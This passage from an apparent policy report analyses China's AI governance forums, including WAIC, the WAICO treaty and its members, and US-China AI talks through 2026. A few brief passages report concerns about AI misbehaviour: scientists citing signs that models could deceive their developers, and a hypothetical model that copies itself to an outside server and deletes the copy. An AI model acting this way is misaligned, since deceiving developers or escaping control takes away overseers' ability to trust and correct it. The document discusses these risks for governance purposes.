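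Yao, Bengio and Russell continued this work through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants first met at Ditchley Park that October and agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. In Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed an international body to connect countries' AI safety authorities and ensure that each adopted a minimum set of precautions, including registering models and setting "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response. They also wanted research into ways for countries to verify one another's claims about AI.

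Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which Hinton attended, asked developers to provide evidence of safety before deploying powerful models and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify. They pointed to signs that some models could already deceive their developers. By then, the summits had dropped the subject of thresholds.

These statements are not government policy, and because the signatories chose to sign, they are weak evidence of what most Chinese researchers think. The Fudan study opens its survey of AI governance with a remark by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who regards AI as the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe and wants people to embrace it. Sutton's view is very different from the warning Andrew Yao gave at the same Shanghai conference two years earlier.

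But official media do give the worried scientists space. At the end of July 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published an interview with Xue (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). He called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and wider harm to society. He said people must keep ultimate control over AI, and described AI that could repeatedly improve itself without human engineers as "a stage that must be avoided".

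Xue's interview with the People's Daily was more flattering to Beijing than his remarks in Washington three months earlier. In Washington, he had asked the United States and China to work together and had conceded that China's system for regulating AI had weaknesses. In the interview, he said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States. When asked whether a pause in AI development could work, he described the danger of self-improving systems but did not say yes or no.

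## China's own AI governance forums and how they work

China attends the AI summits as a guest, and the host sets the terms. Since October 2023, China has also published its own texts and founded its own bodies, for which it either sets the terms or writes the first draft. These texts and bodies range from a short statement of principles to an international organisation with a founding treaty.

| Forum or text | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force |
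|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | China; other governments can voice support | The Chinese government wrote it alone | None |
| World AI Conference, or WAIC | Governments, companies and researchers, by invitation | The organisers issue texts, with no list of endorsing governments | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (2026) | Governments that join the founding agreement | The agreement has rules on this, which official summaries do not describe | A treaty, once in force |
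| UN resolution on capacity building (2024) | All UN members | The General Assembly adopted it by consensus | A recommendation |
| BRICS, Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, APEC | Each group's members | Consensus | Leaders' statements do not bind |

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. His audience came mostly from developing countries, many of which Britain had not invited to Bletchley. Nobody had negotiated the text with Beijing. Its main principles are roughly these:

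- AI should serve people's wellbeing and always remain under human control.
- All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system.
- Anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and no government should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere abroad.
- Governments should not form exclusive groups or disrupt the AI supply chain to hold other countries back.
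- Governments should test AI systems and manage them according to their level of risk.
- Developing countries should have a greater say, and governments should discuss a new international institution for AI within the United Nations.

The principle on sovereignty can also be inconvenient for Beijing. When Italy blocked DeepSeek's service in early 2025, it applied its own laws to a foreign AI product, much as the initiative recommends.

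The principle on testing shows that Beijing already favoured sorting AI systems by risk seven months before it declined to endorse the Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds. The initiative leaves open whether each country would sort systems for itself or all countries would do so together, and the Seoul ministers took up the joint approach.

The initiative has no members, staff or amendment procedure. Other governments can praise it in a joint statement with China, which commits them to little. Chinese officials have mainly used it as a text to cite, and China presents most of its AI diplomacy since then as putting the initiative into practice.

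### WAIC and its declarations

Shanghai has hosted WAIC every year since 2018. It began as a trade fair and largely still is one. Since 2024 the government has also billed it as a high-level meeting on global AI governance, but the two parts barely overlap. Samm Sacks, who attended in July 2026, describes the event in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries by China specialists. Thousands of visitors crowded round humanoid robots in the exhibition hall, while officials and academics gave carefully worded speeches in a building across the street.

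The Chinese organisers choose the guests, as the host does at an AI summit. They also issue texts in the conference's name, without listing the governments that agreed to them. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, by contrast, has a public list of endorsing countries, which does not include China. Because WAIC declarations have no such list, a government that disliked one would not have to refuse it in public, and China cannot easily claim any particular country's support.

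Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference, which issued the Shanghai Declaration on 4 July, six weeks after the Seoul summit. The declaration favours developing AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. It supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and calls for more cooperation with developing countries. On safety, it emphasises data security, privacy and disinformation, and calls on countries to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. It has no equivalent of the Seoul ministers' plan to define how much risk is too much.

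A year later the conference released a longer text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The English version of Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good that benefits mankind". Its 13 points include infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and capacity building. The point on safety is more specific than anything in the Shanghai Declaration. It proposes a widely recognised framework for managing risks, a system for testing and evaluating them, and ways for countries to share information about threats and respond to emergencies.

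This overlaps a good deal with what governments discussed at Seoul, but again leaves out shared thresholds. The plan also supports open-source AI and calls for technical safety guidelines for the communities that build it. Despite its name, it assigns no tasks to particular governments and sets no deadlines, so it is more a list of what Beijing would like to see.

The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended, along with 1,568 experts, of whom 432 were foreign speakers. The figure of 102 combines countries and organisations, so it can't be compared directly with the more than 100 countries at Paris or New Delhi, but the scale is similar.

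The year's theme was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In some of the smaller sessions, Sacks heard participants discuss whether agents should have legal status and liability, and what standards would let one country's agents interact with another's. They also discussed giving humanoid robots identity numbers from manufacture to disposal, so that regulators could monitor them in real time. China's Cyberspace Administration timed the release of an initiative on the global governance of agents to coincide with the conference. It included a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which presumably means that countries should be free to regulate agents differently. Also for the conference, the National Development and Reform Commission published an action plan on AI development, in which it promised to contribute scientific public goods to the Global South.

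### Xi's speech in 2026

Xi attended the conference for the first time in 2026 and gave the keynote address. A premier had represented the leadership at each of the two previous conferences. In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin points out that Xi had previously made his fullest remarks on AI in closed Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. In the keynote, he addressed both the country and foreign governments.

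The passage on loss of control drew the most attention. According to Arcesati, it was Xi's first known mention of this as a risk of AI in particular. He had raised it at a Politburo session in January, but when talking about future technologies in general. Chinese officials have long called for "controllable" AI in policy documents, but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, and "loss of control" is harder to read in those ways.

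Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, and called for an early warning system. Arcesati thinks "inherent" may refer to flaws in models' design, which would suggest that he worries about models behaving unpredictably as well as about people misusing them. But she is cautious about this reading. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as a matter of preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Xi could mean human control in that sense without having a particular view on whether a superintelligent system might escape its developers.

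Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more struck by where Xi placed safety in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end, in a dutiful sentence with other governance topics, but Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also spent longer on it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Beijing could treat the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that they are close to the frontier, she argues, China has to engage with other countries' worries if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is sincere or opportunistic. Chinese rules still place only modest demands on developers of general-purpose models.

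In the rest of the speech, however, Xi restated China's support for open-source AI, which Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found notable because many people had begun to doubt that it could last. Training the largest models costs so much that Chinese companies are tempted to keep them closed and charge for them, and more capable open models could do more harm in the wrong hands. Schaefer thinks Beijing accepts those problems for now because the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models gives it a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But Xi also called for new AI laws, technical systems for monitoring risk and plans for emergencies. Schaefer expects these to bring more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

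In one example of the tension, Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, alarming policymakers in Washington.

### WAICO, from proposal to signature

WAICO is meant to be a permanent organization, unlike WAIC, which is a conference lasting a few days. Premier Li proposed it at the 2025 conference on 26 July, the day the Action Plan came out. CGTN (2026) reported that the official reasons were to practise multilateralism and to answer the Global South's call to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI.

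Few details were public at first, and Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that the charter was still secret. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that any willing government could join and that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

Xi promoted the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to leaders of Pacific countries at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Chinese officials said at a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026, held to launch a white paper on global governance, that China was stepping up preparations and welcomed all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country formally announced that it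 would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before WAIC opened.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists among the attendees the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff to Russia's president. Esther Dweck, minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil.

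António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also attended, which lent the ceremony some standing, but WAICO is not part of the United Nations. The agreement describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, with its headquarters in Shanghai. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had instead called for a new institution to come out of discussions within the UN. That would have needed wide agreement, including from the United States, whereas China could found WAICO with whichever governments were willing.

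### What WAICO is for

Most descriptions of its purposes are broad. According to the Chinese ministry's summary, the organisation is meant to promote international cooperation and keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim.

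Three days after the signing, a Chinese-language Xinhua report was more concrete about what WAICO would do:

1. Its priority would be capacity building, through exchanges on policy, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
2. It would match countries that need something with countries that can supply it. Members would work together on technology and industry, build open-source projects, and use AI across their economies in ways that suit them.
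3. It would support the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024 on digital technology.

In Ma's account a year earlier, the organisation's first job was to draft guidelines. By July 2026, training and trade had taken priority. Members would still discuss policy and share good practice, but Xinhua presented this mainly as preparation for practical projects.

The same report assured prospective members that joining would not affect their cooperation with anyone else or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Both assurances seem aimed at governments that buy American chips or models and fear having to choose sides. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but an organisation that makes these promises is unlikely to inspect laboratories. It is closer to a development agency that also promotes trade than to the nuclear inspectorate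 that Sam Altman proposed as a model in New Delhi, or to the bodies that Chinese scholars have studied as models for the UN.

China may also benefit from the second area of work. When a government in Africa or Central Asia asks WAICO for help with a hospital system or a national language model, China will often be the member best able to provide it. Schaefer calls the organisation a pathway for moving the Global South onto China's "stack", meaning its chips, models and cloud services. That need not be a bad deal for a country that cannot afford the best American models, and she thinks the offer is more attractive than most that China has made in this field.

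### Organs, votes and money

Xinhua reports that the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Neither its report nor the foreign ministry's describes the provisions on structure or decision-making, or says who pays.

These rules will determine how much control China has over WAICO. If votes followed financial contributions, as they roughly do at the World Bank, China would dominate the organisation. If each country had one vote, a majority of small states could in theory outvote China, and if decisions required consensus, any member, including Dominica, could block them. Xinhua's statement that members will uphold "sovereign equality" and build the organisation through consultation points towards one of the last two arrangements. However, many organisations that profess this principle leave most decisions to a small council or a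 powerful secretariat.

Funding may give members more influence than votes do. Members such as Laos and Togo are unlikely to pay for much, so China, as host and by far the largest AI power among the known members, will presumably cover most of the early budget. Paying for the training programmes would give China a large say in what they teach, whatever the voting rules are.

### Who has joined

Nobody seems to have published a complete list of the 29 original signatories. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, "along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries". That makes 28, and China is evidently the twenty-ninth. If this breakdown is right, the original group did not include Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States or any member of the European Union.

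Eight more governments signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| When they signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2026, named in reports | Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela |
| 16 July 2026, not named there | Ten African and eight more Asian countries |
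| 30 July 2026 | Dominica |
| 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

This brings the total to 37. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so one more country must have signed in between or gone unreported. The later signatories count as founders too. Most of them sent an ambassador or, in Vietnam's case, a more junior diplomat to sign, though Brunei and Togo sent ministers.

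Beijing has not named India among the signatories, and India had already avoided committing itself in 2025. It could be one of the eight Asian signatories that remain unidentified, but Chinese officials would very likely have publicized an Indian signature. The same is true of Japan and South Korea, both American allies.

Some members are hard to describe as clients of China. Brazil is a large democracy with an independent foreign policy, and Indonesia endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not endorse. Others, such as Belarus, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, have few alternatives because Western sanctions or export controls limit what they can buy.

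Schaefer wrote in July, before the eight later signatures, that she would not be convinced WAICO was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries had signed. She noted that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had not been especially successful. The additions have not changed the character of the membership much, and China is still the only member with a leading AI industry.

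Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, is sceptical for a different reason. China promises other countries equality and respect for their cultures, and Xi told the conference that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations". Costigan doubts that Beijing would keep to this where it conflicts with its own politics. Her example is Taiwan, which is training a language model on local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would be unlikely to support the project. Ma's promise of membership for "any willing government" presumably did not include Taiwan's either.

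### Ratification

Signing a treaty normally shows that a government intends to join, but the government must take a further step under its own law to be bound. China took that step on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the parliament's annual sessions, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists the vote among several that day, including votes on new laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica.

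China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented the speed as a sign of China's commitment to getting the organisation running, and said China would now work on bringing WAICO into "physical operation".

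Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a government resolution accepting the agreement. The resolution instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026). This suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original and records who has joined.

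Treaties of this kind usually take effect once a certain number of governments have completed the process, but neither the Chinese nor the Russian reports give the number for WAICO. Guo said that Xi had announced in July that the organisation "had come into being". That was true politically, but an organisation does not legally exist until its founding treaty is in force, and in November Chinese officials were still describing WAICO's operation as a future event.

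The International Organization for Mediation, which China also founded recently and which helps governments settle disputes, is the best guide to what may happen next with WAICO. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, and it opened there in October. WAICO is taking a little longer, but if it follows a similar course, it could be operating before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

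### Capacity building at the United Nations

China has won the widest formal support for its ideas on AI at the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that China had drafted on international cooperation in AI capacity building. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

The resolution is about the gap between rich and poor countries. It encourages governments to help developing countries with infrastructure, training, data and research, and it covers only non-military AI. It also asks for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment. "Non-discriminatory" reflects China's usual complaint about export controls, though American diplomats can reply that controls imposed for national security are not discrimination.

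American support was understandable. China had co-sponsored the US resolution that March, and few governments would publicly oppose helping poorer countries to use AI.

China followed up the resolution with an action plan, which Wang Yi presented in New York in September 2024. In it, China promised, among other things, ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December 2024, China also set up a Group of Friends for international cooperation on AI capacity building with Zambia. Such groups are common at the UN and open to any interested member. Diplomats use them to exchange views, agree on joint statements and keep a subject on the agenda, but the groups cannot adopt rules or spend UN money.

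Choosing Zambia as co-chair was sensible diplomacy because it made the group look less like a Chinese project. The group also gave Beijing governments it could later recruit for WAICO, since they were already used to discussing AI with it. No published membership list shows how far the group and WAICO overlap.

### BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and APEC

BRICS has worked on AI since 2023, when Xi announced at its Johannesburg summit that members would form an AI study group. China opened a centre for AI cooperation with the other members in 2024. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement that put the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. At least five BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia. India appears not to have signed, which means that Beijing cannot get BRICS to back WAICO as a bloc,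 because BRICS works by consensus.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation also includes India, alongside China, Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Belarus and four Central Asian countries. Its heads of state issued a text on AI, available in English in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, that is more about money than most such statements. They give a role to the group's Interbank Consortium, through which state banks from the member countries jointly finance projects, and invite members to support AI investments "on a voluntary basis". On governance, they call for a balance between development and security and for closer coordination of technical standards, with respect for national sovereignty. Balancing development and security is China's usual formula, and India presumably had no objection to it, since this organisation also decides by consensus.

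APEC is different because the United States belongs to it. It brings together 21 economies around the Pacific, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, which takes part as "Chinese Taipei". Its leaders adopted a five-year initiative on AI at Gyeongju in 2025, the meeting where Xi promoted WAICO. China chaired APEC in 2026 and hosted the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The chair proposes the year's themes and steers the drafting of the leaders' statement, much as the host of an AI summit does. This gave China an unusual chance to lead the drafting of a text for the United States to agree to. But every member had to agree, which makes APEC a poor place to pass anything the United States opposes. The Russian government published its acceptance of the WAICO agreement on the day the summit opened, which may have been a coincidence.

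## Whether China's forums compete with the summits or complement them

China's forums partly compete with the AI summits. Two forums compete if their organisers claim the same task, seek the same members or ask governments to follow incompatible rules. They complement each other if their texts agree and they either do different work or serve different countries. China's forums and the summits overlap more in 2026 than they did in 2023, mostly because the summits have changed.

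The United Nations now also has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, nine days before governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports for the Asia Society by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. António Guterres used the meeting to promote a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. People and organisations made more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building.

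| | AI summits | WAIC | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The host's guests | The Chinese organisers' guests | Governments that join the agreement, 38 by November 2026 | All UN members |
| Main subject | Frontier risks at first, now access and economic benefits | A trade fair, with talks on governance | Training, technology and projects for developing countries | AI governance in general |
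| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Conference texts | A treaty, once in force | A forum created by a General Assembly resolution |
| Permanence | A new host each time, no staff | Every year in Shanghai | Headquarters and a secretariat | Every year, under the UN |

### Who does what

In 2023 and 2024, China's forums and the summits had little work in common. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul discussed how dangerous the most capable models might become, a question no Chinese forum was trying to settle. Since then the summits have moved towards the subjects China prefers. The New Delhi projects on skills and retraining are close to WAICO's first priority, capacity building. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi expanded China's offer in this area by announcing 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres with the African Union and the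 South-East Asian bloc ASEAN.

A government can use an Indian playbook and also send its officials to Shanghai for training, so this overlap doesn't force it to choose. The summits mostly produce documents and online collections, whereas WAICO is supposed to run courses and projects. WAICO overlaps more with the fund that Guterres proposed, since both would bring skills and technology to the same countries. That overlap matters more because donors can't give the same money to both.

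Neither the New Delhi summit nor WAICO took up severe risks. The WAICO agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, but none of the organisation's three priorities involves testing models or setting limits on them. No Chinese forum is competing to do the work on severe risks that the Seoul ministers planned, and the summits have stopped doing it.

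### Counting the members

The Chinese foreign ministry named only a few of the 29 governments that signed on 16 July, but SESEC lists them all. India, Japan and South Korea are not on its list. The regional breakdown in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds up to only 28. A comparison with SESEC's list shows that AsiaOne counted China among its 12 Asian countries but left out Nicaragua.

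The table below compares that list with the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration that the Embassy of India in Belgrade published. It leaves out Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia, which endorsed the declaration later, because none of them founded WAICO.

| Region | Founded WAICO and endorsed New Delhi | Founded WAICO but did not endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Oman, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan |
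| Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba | Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Rest of Europe | Serbia | Belarus |
| Total | 17 | 12 |

Seventeen of WAICO's 29 founders, or 59%, had endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration five months earlier. Of the 126 other UN members outside the OECD, 36 endorsed it, or 29%, so the founders were about twice as likely to have done so. This comparison leaves out the OECD's 38 members because none is a known member of WAICO and all except Türkiye have endorsed the declaration, counting the late joiners Colombia and Costa Rica.

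The founders were more likely to endorse the declaration, the opposite of what would be expected if the two forums were competing for members. Some governments are probably interested in AI diplomacy and join most initiatives, while many others join none. The eight countries that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July fit this explanation less well, since only Iran and Tanzania had endorsed the declaration. Including them brings the overlap to 19 of 37 (51%), still well above 29%.

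The 12 founders that did not endorse may have had reasons unrelated to China. Pakistan, for example, is a long-standing rival of India and is unlikely to have wanted to add to an Indian success.

Endorsing the declaration required nothing of a government, and signing the WAICO agreement has required little so far, so the count is only moderate evidence that governments see the two as compatible. Kazakhstan provides a harder test. On 25 June 2026 its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed a declaration in Washington that brought the country into Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. A partnership on chips and their suppliers would seem the American project most likely to be incompatible with a Chinese one,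 yet Kazakhstan evidently saw no need to choose between them.

Kenya has gone further. It belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, helped found the platform for public-interest AI that France launched in Paris, and is a founding member of WAICO. Unlike China, it also endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

Many countries that attend the summits have not joined WAICO. None of the 11 members of the leaders' group at Seoul has joined, and about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to PTI's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), three times as many as have joined WAICO. The summits still give China an audience of rich countries that its own organisation cannot, and China would lose that audience if it tried to replace the summits.

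### Rules that might clash

So far the summits and China's forums have produced few rules that could conflict. The New Delhi projects are voluntary, and the public summaries of the WAICO agreement contain nothing about how members must regulate AI. The texts also have much in common, including respect for national sovereignty and support for wider access and open-source AI.

Technical standards are a more likely source of conflict. SESEC reports that WAICO's Council will make decisions and can set up working groups, while a Secretariat will carry the decisions out. If one of these groups recommended a way for AI agents to identify themselves to one another, and American companies adopted a different one, a hospital in a member country that bought software using both methods would have to pay to make them work together or choose one supplier. SESEC considers it an open question whether members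 will get real variety or end up adopting Chinese standards.

The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A European government could follow the work on standards as an observer without joining, much as China has followed the summits. Graylin, who wrote the WAICO part of the Asia Society's collection, lists an OECD country asking for observer status among the developments to watch.

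### Two readings of WAICO

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She says Xi is betting that it will appeal to developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules set by institutions they did not build. She expects countries that turn to Shanghai to become dependent on Chinese technology.

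Her argument is more about Washington than about the summits. She says WAICO targets a Western body, the Global Partnership on AI, which is a group of governments founded in 2020 and now attached to the OECD. SESEC also compares WAICO to the partnership. The partnership resembles WAICO more than the summits do, because it is permanent and runs joint projects.

The idea of a contest over governance has a weak point, because American officials told the New Delhi summit that they rejected global governance altogether. Washington mainly offers developing countries American technology. Schaefer may well be right that the two powers are competing for customers, but they would be doing so even without WAICO, and the dependence she expects is still a forecast about an organisation that has not started work.

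Some Chinese commentators also see WAICO as a victory over the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported their claim that the Trump administration had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. This is doubtful because the two governments were already discussing AI in May, two months before the signing.

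On the complementary view, China adds to the existing forums without abandoning any of them. It has attended every summit and endorsed three of the four declarations open to it. Its officials also still call the United Nations the main channel. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said again that the UN should have a central role, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

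This evidence is weaker than it looks, because endorsing a vague declaration and praising the United Nations commit China to little. When Beijing wanted a permanent organisation, it founded one outside the UN. If governments agree to create the proposed UN fund, a better test will be whether China contributes to it or keeps its money for the Shanghai organisation.

Graylin concludes that China intends its forums to compete with the summits, but that the forums' actual work complements them. The membership count supports his view of the work. His view of China's intentions is harder to establish, since it depends on what Chinese leaders hope WAICO will become. His advice to Western governments makes sense whether the forums compete or complement. He recommends engaging with WAICO, for example by connecting its programmes to the UN fund, because staying away would leave China to run AI training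 for developing countries on its own terms.

### Direct talks with Washington

China can also discuss AI directly with the United States, without a summit host deciding its place. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

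Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met at the APEC summit in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a more definite limit than anything in the AI summit declarations, although the leaders provided no way to check compliance. It applies only to the two governments' decisions to use nuclear weapons and does not restrict what either may develop. The governments held no further formal talks on AI for about two years.

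President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the idea. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations discussed guardrails for AI and planned a protocol on best practices to stop criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times said almost the reverse, so each side attributed the talks to the other's weakness. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the visit as bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Some of the specialists DigiChina consulted were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

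On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". China's commerce ministry then announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

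In 2024 the foreign ministry had led China's side. Moving the subject to the trade talks gave it to the officials who negotiate tariffs and market access. That may suit Beijing, which has always treated American export controls as part of the AI question. But it also means that trade disputes could disrupt discussions of safety.

Xi and Trump met at the White House that Thursday and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", but Guo referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental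 dialogue".

Bessent said future talks might cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These are close to the two examples of severe risk in the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China would not endorse. If Chinese officials discuss them privately with the Americans, that would fit the idea that Beijing objects less to specific limits when it has an equal part in writing them. But the list is Bessent's, and Chinese officials have described the agenda only in general terms.

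In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the US and Chinese governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and inform each other about serious incidents. They had not committed to slowing development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On November 17, before that month's talks had taken place, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

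It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. Suppose a Chinese company found that its model had copied itself to an outside server and then deleted the copy within an hour. The company would probably prefer not to tell American officials, who would probably want to know. Graylin heard a proposal in Shanghai for such cases, under which the two countries would keep their own laws but agree on a common list of incident types, a report format and thresholds for urgency. Its supporters cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries.

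### Whether the talks make the summits matter less

If the talks with Washington were a substitute for the summits, China should take the summits more seriously when the talks have stopped, but it has not done so consistently. In May 2024, when the talks had just begun, it sent a delegation to Seoul whose leader no host named. In February 2025, after the talks had lapsed, it sent a vice premier to Paris. But in February 2026, when the talks had still not resumed, it sent a vice-minister to New Delhi with little to announce. Four summits are in any case too few to show a pattern.

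On severe risks, however, Beijing now has good reasons to prefer talks with Washington to the summits. In those talks it is treated as an equal, can speak privately, and deals with the government that controls what it wants most. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for the United States to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists, which no summit host can do. The summits have also largely stopped discussing severe risks, so China loses little by discussing them elsewhere.

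Unlike the summits, the talks give China no chance to speak to developing countries or to be seen agreeing with Europeans while the Americans refuse. They are also fragile. The 2024 talks stopped after one round, and people Graylin met in China doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Sending a delegation to a summit every year or so takes little effort and gives China a fallback if the talks are interrupted again.

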